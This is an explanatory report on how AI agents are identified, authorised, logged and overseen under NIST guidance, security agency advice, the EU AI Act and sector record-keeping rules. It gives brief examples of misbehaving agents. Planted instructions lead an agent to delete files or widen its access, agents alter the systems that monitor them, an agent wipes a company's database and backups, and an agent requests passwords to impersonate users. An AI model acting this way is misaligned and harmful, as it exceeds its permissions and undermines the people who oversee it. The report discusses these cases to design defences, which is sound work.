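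| | Advanced Photon Source | PegasusAI Studio | GlueX proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Partly in use, partly recommended | In use, mainly by its developers | Not built |
| Identity in the records | The authenticated caller | The user | The user and the agent |
| What an agent may run | Approved tools, procedures and devices | Whatever the user may run, with some approvals | Registered workflows |
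| When a person must approve | Before consequential or irreversible actions, if the harness supports it | Before every workflow submission and before writing outside the project's folders | Before important changes, with each approval tied to one proposal |
| What the system records | Every tool call and its result | Jobs and usage, with conversations only by consent | The agent's inputs, its actions, and the tools and policies in force |

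Some of the differences in the rules are justified. A wrong command can damage an instrument, while a failed computing job often only wastes time, so the Advanced Photon Source has good reason to put limits in its control software. Whether a log names the agent depends much less on the equipment, so a common rule on naming agents in logs would be easier to defend.

DOE could make such a rule binding by adding it to the contracts under which private companies operate Argonne and Jefferson Lab. Its agreements with partners could extend the rule to other organisations. Until then, an experiment that uses a beamline at one laboratory and a supercomputer at another may leave records that do not match. The American Science Cloud's single login can carry the scientist's identity between the two, but one laboratory might log the film-mapper by name while the other logs only the scientist.

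## What do US government guidelines for agents recommend?

If both laboratories followed the same federal guideline, their records of the film-mapper would be easier to match. NIST is developing several guidelines that apply to agents, and US security agencies have published advice with allied governments. Private organisations don't have to follow any of these documents unless a contract or law requires it.

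### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists three priorities: supporting industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols for agents, and researching agent security and identity. Partners include NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation.

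Under this approach, companies do much of the technical drafting, while NIST gathers evidence, runs demonstrations and publishes guidance. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, had asked for industry-led standards in November 2025, along with rules that vary with risk and context. Companies know their own products best and can often agree on a format quickly, but they have less reason to write standards that expose their products' faults or make it easy for customers to leave.

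The initiative began with two consultations, one on threats to agents, technical safeguards and ways to assess them, which closed on 9 March, and one on agents' identity, which closed on 2 April. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under that name, it helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026).

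NIST has not changed its earlier documents since the renaming, so anyone looking for guidance has to search for both "AI" and "SI".

### From a concept paper to a practice guide

The identity consultation concerned the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Much of the paper consists of questions, although IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes it as detailing best practices. One question is whether an agent's identifying information should be permanent or last only for a task. If the film-mapper received a new identity every weekend, the laboratory could cancel one without affecting the next, but it would find it harder to collect everything the film-mapper had done in a year.

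Booth and colleagues propose work in five areas: identifying agents, authorizing them, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions, and tracking the data that flows through them. In the last and least familiar area, an organisation would record the prompts and sources an agent had taken in, and use that record to decide what the agent may do next. For example, the film-mapper might be allowed to replace its own files until it read another group's notes, after which a person would have to approve each replacement. This addresses prompt injection more directly than a fixed list of permissions. But somebody would have to decide which sources to trust, or an agent that reads widely would soon need approval for everything.

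The concept paper considers two standards for managing accounts and access policies, in addition to the login and token standards that many agents already use. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. A laboratory that retired the film-mapper could use SCIM to remove it from the beamline, the supercomputer and the dataset together. Next Generation Access Control represents policies as a graph of users, objects and their attributes, and can change those policies when an event occurs, such as the end of the booked beam time.

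The paper's initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal came from outside those organisations. A company that followed the resulting guidance would know more about its own agents but might still be unable to recognise agents from outside.

Biometric Update reports that NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses as well. NIST explained in an August post that these are harder because a company has little or no control over its customers' agents. If a customer has given an agent a password, the company may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO standards body is looking at agent credentials bound to users' identities, but this work is at an early stage.

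According to Biometric Update, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said the agency usually starts this kind of project when the standards are more mature. This time it asked for feedback on the concept paper first and received more than 600 responses.

The project will demonstrate agents in enterprise and consumer settings. Booth and colleagues suggested three enterprise cases: assistants for everyday office work, agents that analyse security data, and agents that develop and deploy software. The software case would probably help the most organisations soonest, since companies already merge large numbers of changes written by agents. It would also test whether access rules can keep up with an automated pipeline, where a change may reach customers within minutes.

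The final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series. These guides describe example systems that the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, has built from commercially available products, in enough detail for others to copy them. The NCCoE project page lists no guide yet, so organisations already deploying agents have to choose their own designs.

### The ten design tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) gives the clearest indication of what the guide will recommend. This NIST post of 27 October sets out ten tenets for systems that manage agents' identities. Harold Booth wrote it with Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE.

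The table, based on Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, groups their main requirements by subject. Its rows do not correspond one to one with the ten tenets.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Example from the weekend experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent is an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | An agent impersonates a person, and the log cannot separate them | The film-mapper has its own credential |
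| Each agent can be traced to whoever launched it | Nobody can find the person responsible | The analysis agent's record leads back to the scientist |
| Access is minimal | Rights accumulate until an agent can reach far more than it needs | The agent may add files to one folder |
| Access is temporary and revocable | A stolen or forgotten credential keeps working | All access ends on Monday at 08:00 |
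| People become involved as the stakes rise | A serious action goes ahead with no human review | Another group must agree before the agent replaces its files |
| What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | Text that the agent reads leads it to expand its own access | A planted sentence cannot change the weekend policy |
| Actions go into a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | An agent hides or misreports what it did | The log is on a server the agent cannot write to directly |

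A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. Preventing this requires several tenets working together, and NIST recommends combining delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. A deterministic decision is always the same for the same request, policy and circumstances, which a language model cannot guarantee.

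All four are needed, because removing any one leaves a gap. Suppose someone plants an instruction for the film-mapper to delete another group's results. Without delegation, the request looks like the scientist's own and the server may allow it. Without least privilege, the agent itself may have permission to delete the files. If the agent can edit its policy, the planted instruction can include changing the policy first. If a model makes the access decision, the right wording might also lead that model to allow the deletion.

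NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Guardrails are the training, instructions and filters meant to keep a model from misbehaving. If a filter stopped 99% of planted instructions and a company's agents encountered 500 in a year, about five would get through. An access rule outside the model would still stop the agents from carrying out any of those five that exceeded their permissions.

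Organisations are supposed to apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, the environment it runs in, and the data, tools and skills it can use. A read-only agent that searches public datasets therefore needs fewer safeguards than one that moves an instrument.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Two of the hardest requirements are probably tracing an agent to whoever launched it across several organisations and keeping access minimal in exploratory research.

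One reader of NIST's August post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. Better technology would not remove this objection. Another reader pointed out that the work can drift from its original purpose even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid. The tenets can limit the harm from such drift but cannot prevent it.

### How SP 800-53 controls and overlays work

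The controls in SP 800-53 are specific enough for an auditor to test, whereas a design tenet is too general. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and audit and accountability (AU). Each control states a requirement and often leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it must review something. Many controls also have optional enhancements that make them stricter. A companion document, SP 800-53A, explains how to assess the controls.

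Organisations usually begin with a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay can then add or remove controls, set values that the controls leave open, or explain how a general requirement applies.

Control AC-6, on least privilege, limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to the access their assigned tasks require. An agent is such a process, so AC-6 already covers it. Compliance is harder to test for an agent, because an auditor can compare an employee's access with a job description but may find no written description of the film-mapper agent's task.

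Control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identities of those involved. For example, an entry might show that the scientist's account replaced a file on the dataset's server on Sunday at 03:14. That entry could appear to satisfy every item even if an agent had used the account while the scientist was asleep.

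An overlay could close both gaps. The additions and tests in this table are illustrations, not NIST's wording.

| Control | What an agent version could add | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | A written limit for each task, access that ends with the task, no wider access for sub-agents, and a check outside the model | Have the agent request a forbidden change and confirm that the server refuses |
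| AU-3, content of audit records | The agent's identity as well as the user's, the versions of its model and instructions, the rule that allowed the action, and any approval | Pick one changed file and trace it back to a person's instruction |

One enhancement to AC-6 requires an organisation to review users' privileges but leaves the interval blank for the organisation to fill in. An annual review would miss an agent that exists for one weekend, so an overlay could require a review before each new kind of task and after each change of model. Another control, AU-9, protects logs and logging tools from unauthorised changes. An overlay could explicitly forbid agents from altering the systems that monitor them. Two of OpenAI's agents altered such systems in October.

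### The agent overlays are still to come

NIST proposed its AI overlays in a concept paper in August 2025. On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST plans overlays for five cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers.

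The project page links to one overlay text, an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). NIST released this discussion draft in January 2026 for a workshop and asked for comments by 13 February. The page, last updated on 20 October, lists no draft for either kind of agent system.

The division between single-agent and multi-agent systems may be awkward in practice. The weekend experiment begins with one agent and becomes a multi-agent system when the film-mapper starts the analysis agent, perhaps while everyone is asleep. A laboratory would be safer applying the multi-agent overlay from the start to any agent that can launch others.

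The overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information against problems such as a leaked dataset, an altered file or a beamline that agents have overloaded. A laboratory will still need scientific provenance to check whether an agent ran twenty analyses and reported only the best one.

### Advice from six security agencies

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published on 1 May 2026, is the most directly usable of these documents for an organisation that buys agents from others. Its publishers are CISA and the NSA in the United States, together with the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It divides the risks into five kinds:

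- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, so a single compromise does more damage.
- **Design and configuration:** the people who set up the system leave weaknesses in it, such as poorly separated environments.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody intended.
- **Structure:** agents, tools and data sources depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread.
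- **Accountability:** people cannot easily reconstruct how the system reached a decision or who is responsible for it.

Several kinds of risk can combine in one incident. Enterprise Security Tech describes a scenario from the guidance in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments, changes contracts or steals data while appearing legitimate in the audit log. The excessive permissions make these actions possible, and the misleading log delays their discovery because the agent's account had permission for each one.

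The agencies recommend giving every agent a distinct identity with narrow privileges and strong authentication, and verifying it continuously as it works rather than only when it first connects. They also advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, avoid unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and require a person's approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers should decide which actions are high-impact, since an agent that classified its own actions could avoid needing approval.

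An incident at PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses, shows what the advice is meant to prevent. In May 2026 an AI agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's entire production database and its backups, IT Brew reports. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. Narrower access or an approval step would probably have stopped it. Backups that the agent could not reach would have limited the damage even if those controls had failed.

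Such incidents may be common. IT Brew also cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that exposed data, disrupted operations or lost money. The figure depends on what the companies counted as an incident, and many may have been far less serious than PocketOS's.

The guidance treats agent security largely as an extension of existing cybersecurity practice. Organisations can therefore start applying it at once, but they have to decide much of the detail themselves. For example, one laboratory could classify any deletion as "high-impact", while another could include only the deletion of irreplaceable data.

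### Agents in the Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, Internal Report 8596, is meant for planning a whole security programme. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on it the following month.

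Agents can appear in all three. A laboratory has to secure the film-mapper, may use another agent to sort security alerts, and may face an intruder's agents. An agent that analyses security alerts needs access to sensitive data across many systems, and Booth and colleagues rate its risk as higher for this reason. Adding one to improve an organisation's defences therefore also gives attackers a more valuable target.

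The outcomes in the underlying framework already include managing the identities of users, services and hardware, limiting their access, and keeping logs for continuous monitoring. An agent can count as a service. The outcomes do not specify which fields a log needs or when a token should expire, so an organisation using the profile still has to select controls to achieve them.

### Where the documents differ or leave gaps

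The tenets and SP 800-53 make different assumptions about what an agent is. Control IA-2 requires a system to identify each user and associate that identity with the processes acting for the user. A laboratory could read this as permission to log the film-mapper's actions under the scientist's identity. Control IA-9 fits the tenets better because it requires systems to identify services and applications before communicating with them. The agent overlays could resolve the difference by requiring both controls, so that every record names the agent and the person.

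The six agencies want human approval for high-impact actions, while NIST warns in its August post that too many requests train people to click "allow". The two positions are compatible if approvals are rare, but there is no common threshold for how rare they should be. NIST also warns about a related weakness in MCP, which lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. An agent could use this feature to request a password and then impersonate the user. MCP's documentation advises against using the feature for sensitive information.

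The tenets address prompt injection, but NIST, NSA and CISA exclude it from their definition of a control incident. In TechRadar, a contributor from Mitiga recommends that companies keep an inventory of each agent's owner, access and model, which would help regardless of what caused an incident.

David Soto, chief information security officer at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting" and called for amending existing policies to explain what they mean for agents. The overlays are designed to do this for SP 800-53. Until drafts for agents appear, organisations have to work out how each control applies to agents.

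| Document | Date and status | Identity | Access | Records | Oversight | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues, concept paper | February 2026, comments closed | Asks how to distinguish agents from people | Asks how to set least privilege | Asks how to make logs tamper-proof | Asks how to link approvals to a person | Nobody |
| Booth, ten tenets | October 2026, published as a blog post | A distinct, traceable identity for each agent | Minimal, temporary and revocable | Tamper-evident and beyond the agent's control | People involved as the stakes rise | Nobody |
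| SP 800-53 | In use, not specific to agents | Users, their processes, and services | Only what assigned tasks require | Event, time, place, source, outcome and identities | General controls for monitoring and response | Federal agencies, and others through contracts or their own choice |
| NIST, agent overlays | Planned, no agent draft listed in October 2026 | To be set | To be set | To be set | To be set | Nobody yet |
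| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | May 2026, published | A distinct identity with strong authentication | Narrow, starting with low-risk tasks | Enough to establish responsibility | Approval for high-impact actions | Nobody |
| Cyber AI Profile | December 2025, preliminary draft | Managed identities for users, services and hardware | Least privilege | Logs for continuous monitoring | Defined roles and responsibilities | Nobody |
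| NIST, NSA and CISA, incident practices | October 2026, published | Revoke credentials used in an incident | Restrict access before work begins | Preserve logs and other evidence | Monitoring and automatic shutdown | Nobody |

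## What do international standards and existing laws require?

Most of the US guidelines are voluntary, but organisations that use agents may have to obey other rules. A drug company whose agent corrects a test result in a safety study must comply with a 1997 US rule on electronic records. An employer in the European Union (EU) that lets an agent rank job applicants will have logging and oversight duties from December 2027. Customers may also ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard.

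### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation governs its AI. An outside auditor checks these arrangements and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with yearly follow-up audits.

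The certificate does not show that any particular agent behaves well. A company could hold one even if its agent sometimes obeys planted instructions, as long as the company had assessed that risk, decided how to treat it and followed its own procedures. The certificate may also cover only one division or product. Buyers should read its scope and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the standard's reference controls that the company applies and gives reasons for omitting the others. The reference control on event logs requires an organisation to decide when to keep them, which must include at least the time the system is in use, but does not specify which fields they must contain.

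The standard has no separate requirements for agents, so auditors have to apply its general ones. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links its clauses to operational logs, version histories, and records of where models and data came from. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents*, an opinion piece, adds that an organisation should review each registered agent regularly and retire it when nobody needs it. For the film-mapper, an auditor might ask for the following:

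| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the agent? | A register entry with its owner, purpose and access |
| Has the laboratory assessed the risks? | A dated assessment that covers prompt injection and sub-agents, with a decision on each risk |
| Does it control changes? | Versions of the model, harness and instructions, and the name of whoever approved each change |
| Does anybody use the logs? | A sample of entries, and notes from the people who reviewed them |
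| What does the model's supplier have to do? | A contract that divides the responsibilities |
| Does the laboratory learn from failures? | The report on the two hundred overwritten files, and proof that it made the correction |

An auditor would typically check that the laboratory had tested its shutdown procedure, but would not try to hijack the agent.

### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

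The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. A laboratory that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime |
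| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a design for automated compliance checks, treats the system's identifier, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags as mandatory, but this list is its own interpretation of the Act. Surapani and colleagues point out that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability and leaves the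 technical design open.

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* recommends recording what an agent requested, what happened, and which versions of the model and policy were in force. Such a record would have exposed the wrong grid spacing at Brookhaven. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that logging becomes harder when several agents contribute to one decision, because no single log contains the whole decision.

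A log can also satisfy Article 12 without making oversight possible. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record must contain the information a person needs to judge the decision. If a recruitment agent's log shows a score of 41 and a rejection but not the criteria behind the score, a recruiter has no basis for reversing the decision.

Asking a person to approve every action does not solve this. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that doing so "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose", and NIST shares this concern.

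Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a record for software development with these duties in mind. When someone commits a code change, a program signs a statement that links the change to the logs of every agent session that affected it. The statement must name an accountable owner and the harness, but it need not name a human reviewer. A company that used the format to demonstrate oversight would have to make the reviewer field compulsory. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, do not report any use of the design.

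### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

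According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to missing technical standards. If a company follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has officially listed for this purpose), regulators presume it meets the matching legal requirements. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out that month and the others were still in development.

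The others include the standards that matter most for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1), one on cybersecurity (prEN 18282), and an international draft on AI system logs (ISO/IEC 24970). All three cover AI systems in general. Nannini and colleagues expect the cybersecurity standard to deal with limits on an agent's privileges, and argue that software outside the model should enforce those limits. They infer this from the Act's requirements, because most of the drafts were confidential.

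The 2025 specification TS 104 223 from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technology, covers AI in general. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and it requires operators to log system and user actions.

The postponement also extends a grace period. The Act will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin unless its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model. Agents may lose this protection quickly because their developers often replace the underlying AI model, but the regulation does not specify whether that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

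### Which agents are high-risk?

The Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on them as "only preliminary". The July regulation mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a technology list that assessment bodies use when they apply for official status. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act faces significant obstacles in governing agents because the EU wrote it before agents were widely used.

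Classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens CVs or assesses creditworthiness is high-risk, while one that writes code usually triggers only transparency duties under the Act. The film-mapper's work is not on the list of high-risk uses, but an agent that the same laboratory used to rank job applicants would be high-risk.

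A company cannot avoid the duties for high-risk systems just by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent marketed for almost any purpose can count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The draft guidelines also treat linked agents as one system when their combined work serves a high-risk purpose, and adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission may revise them.

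Customers can also become providers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool to create an agent that sifts CVs. The organisation must prepare technical documentation, assess whether the agent complies with the Act and register it, even though another company built the model.

Agents that control laboratory equipment could be high-risk if they are safety components. The July regulation narrowed that term. A component meant to optimise performance does not serve a safety function, though it can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property. An agent that chooses where to measure a film would probably not qualify, but one that decides when to shut off a dangerous X-ray beam might, if EU product law covers the equipment and requires an outside assessment. The EU will set equivalent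 requirements for machinery, including many laboratory robots, through a separate law.

### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The July regulation amended other parts of Article 2 but not this one. A film-mapper that a laboratory built only for its own experiments would therefore fall outside the Act.

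A commercial coding agent would not qualify for the research exemption, even if a scientist used it only for research, because its maker developed it for other purposes too. The Act's introduction explains that such systems remain subject to the rules. This makes little difference at most beamlines, where the work is not high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants is not exempt just because a research institute uses it, since hiring is not research.

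Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development of AI systems before they reach the market or enter service, but not tests in real-world conditions. If the laboratory later sold the film-mapper to hospitals for analysing patients' samples, neither exemption would cover that use. Other laws still apply under both exemptions, so a laboratory whose research agent reads patients' records must comply with data protection law.

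### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has published guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists four areas, which the framework turns into these main recommendations:

- **Limit the risks beforehand.** Choose suitable tasks, and restrict the agent's autonomy, tools and data.
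- **Keep people accountable.** Divide responsibilities clearly, and require approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.
- **Use technical controls throughout the agent's life.** Test it before deployment, let it reach only approved services, introduce it gradually and monitor it.
- **Help users act responsibly.** Tell them what the agent can do, and train them to supervise it.

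The framework also recommends that agents have their own identities. Surapani and colleagues note that it calls for traceability and auditability. It applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether the organisation builds or buys them. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

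The framework would give the film-mapper's developers more practical advice than the AI Act, which has no duties specific to low-risk research agents. But the framework has no penalties of its own, and a company under commercial pressure may skip the expensive parts, such as continuous monitoring.

### Sectors that already require attributable records

Several industries had strict record-keeping rules long before AI agents existed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies 21 CFR Part 11 to electronic records that its other rules require. The regulation requires companies to limit access to authorised people, validate their systems, and keep secure, computer-generated audit trails that show when somebody created, changed or deleted a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry.

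European rules for manufacturing medicines include similar requirements in Annex 11, on computerised systems, under which companies should record who changed data and why. The draft of Annex 22, on AI, that the European Commission put out for consultation in July 2025 would keep large language models out of critical manufacturing applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow them in other applications if qualified people checked the output.

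The US health privacy law, HIPAA, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to give each user of electronic patient data a unique identifier, and to record and examine activity in the systems that hold the data. Its security rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", which could allow an agent to have its own identifier. For many purposes other than treatment, organisations must also limit the use of patient data to the minimum necessary.

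The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires US securities firms to keep many business records for three or six years. They can store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete audit trail from which they can recreate the original.

Under EU financial rules, investment firms have for years identified software that makes decisions, as NIST now recommends for AI agents. When a firm reports a trade, it must name the person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision. The firm gives each algorithm a unique designation that it never reuses.

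### An agent's entry in a drug safety study

Suppose an agent checks blood results from an animal study that a company will submit to the FDA. It finds that an import error turned an enzyme reading of 41.2 into 412, and corrects it. Part 11 applies, along with Part 58, the FDA's rule on laboratory safety studies. The database might write this entry:

```
{
  "record":      "study 118, sample 0412, liver enzyme ALT",
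  "old_value":   "412 units per litre",
  "new_value":   "41.2 units per litre",
  "reason":      "decimal point lost on import; see
                  instrument file 0412, line 7",
  "changed_at":  "2026-12-01 09:14:31 UTC",
  "changed_by":  "agent blood-checker, version 3.2",
  "responsible": "A. Example, study data manager",
  "signature":   { "name":      "A. Example",
                   "signed_at": "2026-12-01 10:02:10 UTC",
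                   "meaning":   "reviewed and approved" }
}
```

| Part of the entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| old_value, new_value | Under both rules, a change must not obscure the original entry |
| reason | Part 58 requires a reason for each change |
| changed_at | Part 11 requires a time stamp, and Part 58 a date |
| changed_by | It separates the agent's changes from the data manager's own |
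| responsible | Part 58 requires the name of the responsible individual |
| signature | Part 11 requires the signer's name, the time and the meaning of any signature |

The film-mapper's log entry from the weekend experiment would not be enough, because it identified the agent and the scientist but had no field for an earlier value or a reason. The reason should also point to something a reviewer can check, in this case the instrument file.

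Other FDA rules and the company's own procedures, not Part 11, determine which corrections need a signature. If this change needs one, the agent cannot sign with the data manager's password, because Part 11 requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual and be used only by that person.

The agent must not be able to edit the audit trail, and the company must keep the trail for as long as it has to keep the result. For this kind of study, that usually means at least two years after the FDA approves the drug or five years after the company submits the results, whichever period is shorter.

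Validation may be the hardest requirement, because the company has to show that the system performs accurately and consistently even though a language model's answers vary and its supplier may update it. A safer design would let the agent propose the correction and have a conventional, validated program check it against the instrument file before changing anything.

### How the rules compare and where they conflict

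| Rule | Identity | Access | Records | Oversight | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Defined responsibilities | Set by the organisation's risk assessment | Event logs, with contents left open | Internal audits and management reviews | Organisations that choose certification |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No general rule on naming agents | Cybersecurity suited to the risks | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | People able to understand, override and stop the system | Providers and deployers, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
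| Singapore's framework | An identity for each agent | Limited tools, data and services | Traceable and auditable | Approval at important points | Nobody |
| FDA, Parts 11 and 58 | A responsible individual | Authorised people only | Original values, times and reasons, kept for years | Signatures where other rules require them | Companies whose studies support FDA applications |
| EU medicines rules, Annex 11 | The person who entered or changed the data | Authorised people only | Changes and the reasons for them | Draft Annex 22 would add human checks on language models | Makers of medicines for the EU market |
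| HIPAA | A unique identifier for each user | Minimum necessary, for many uses | Activity in systems with patient data | No rule specific to AI | US healthcare organisations and their contractors |
| Rule 17a-4 | The individual who changed a record, where applicable | Not its main subject | Unalterable, or with a full audit trail | No rule specific to AI | US securities firms |

Laws differ on who or what a record must name. The FDA's rule on safety studies requires a named individual, while an EU trade report can name an algorithm without naming a person. A log that names both the agent and a responsible person would suit either rule, which is another reason to use the delegation tokens that already carry both names.

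The conflict over how long to keep records is more serious. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act requires records to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. An employer whose AI recruitment agent logs every CV should therefore decide before deployment what to delete after six months and what to keep longer, for instance to defend against a discrimination claim.

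The GDPR's right to erasure does not override a company's duty to keep personal data under EU law or an EU member state's law. This exception does not cover US retention rules. A securities firm that must keep a European client's messages under Rule 17a-4 therefore needs another legal ground to keep them if the client asks for their deletion.

Erasing personal details and keeping only their cryptographic hashes may suit an AI Act log, but under Rule 17a-4 the messages an agent sends to clients about the firm's business can be records that the firm has to keep. A firm that erased them early would be in breach, even though it could use the hashes to prove that the messages had existed.

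## How have federal security rules reached private organisations before?

US agencies write most of their security rules for themselves. Private organisations tend to become subject to the rules later, when an agency, a customer or an insurer makes compliance a condition of something they want.

| Route | What the organisation wants | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase condition | To sell to the government | FedRAMP, for cloud services, since 2011 |
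| Flow-down | To work for a company that sells to the government | SP 800-171, in the defence supply chain, since the mid-2010s |
| Grant condition | Federal research money | The human-subjects rule, since 1991 |
| Access condition | Data that an agency controls | NIH's terms for genomic data, since January 2025 |
| Legal or insurance benefit | Protection against lawsuits or losses | Ohio's 2018 law, which rewards use of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework |

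### Selling cloud services to the government

In December 2011, the White House budget office set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Until then, each agency assessed a cloud service for itself, so a supplier with ten agency customers might go through ten assessments. Under FedRAMP, the supplier implements a set of controls from SP 800-53 and usually pays an accredited firm to test them. Other agencies can then reuse the resulting authorization.

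In 2019, congressional auditors found that 15 of 24 large agencies used some cloud services without a FedRAMP authorization. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022, and agencies still ask for authorization. ExecutiveGov's *CBP Seeks Industry Input on Border Patrol Data Platform* (2026) reports that US Customs and Border Protection wants vendors with experience of platforms that have FedRAMP or comparable authorization.

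FedRAMP also affects purchases between private companies. A defence contractor that stores sensitive defence information with an outside cloud provider must ensure the provider meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's "Moderate" set (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). Even a provider with no federal customers therefore needs these controls to keep the contractor's business.

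### How SP 800-171 reached defence contractors

NIST published SP 800-171 in June 2015. It adapts SP 800-53 for organisations outside the government that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret, such as many engineering drawings. The version that defence contracts use has 110 requirements, including limiting what each user can do and logging what they did.

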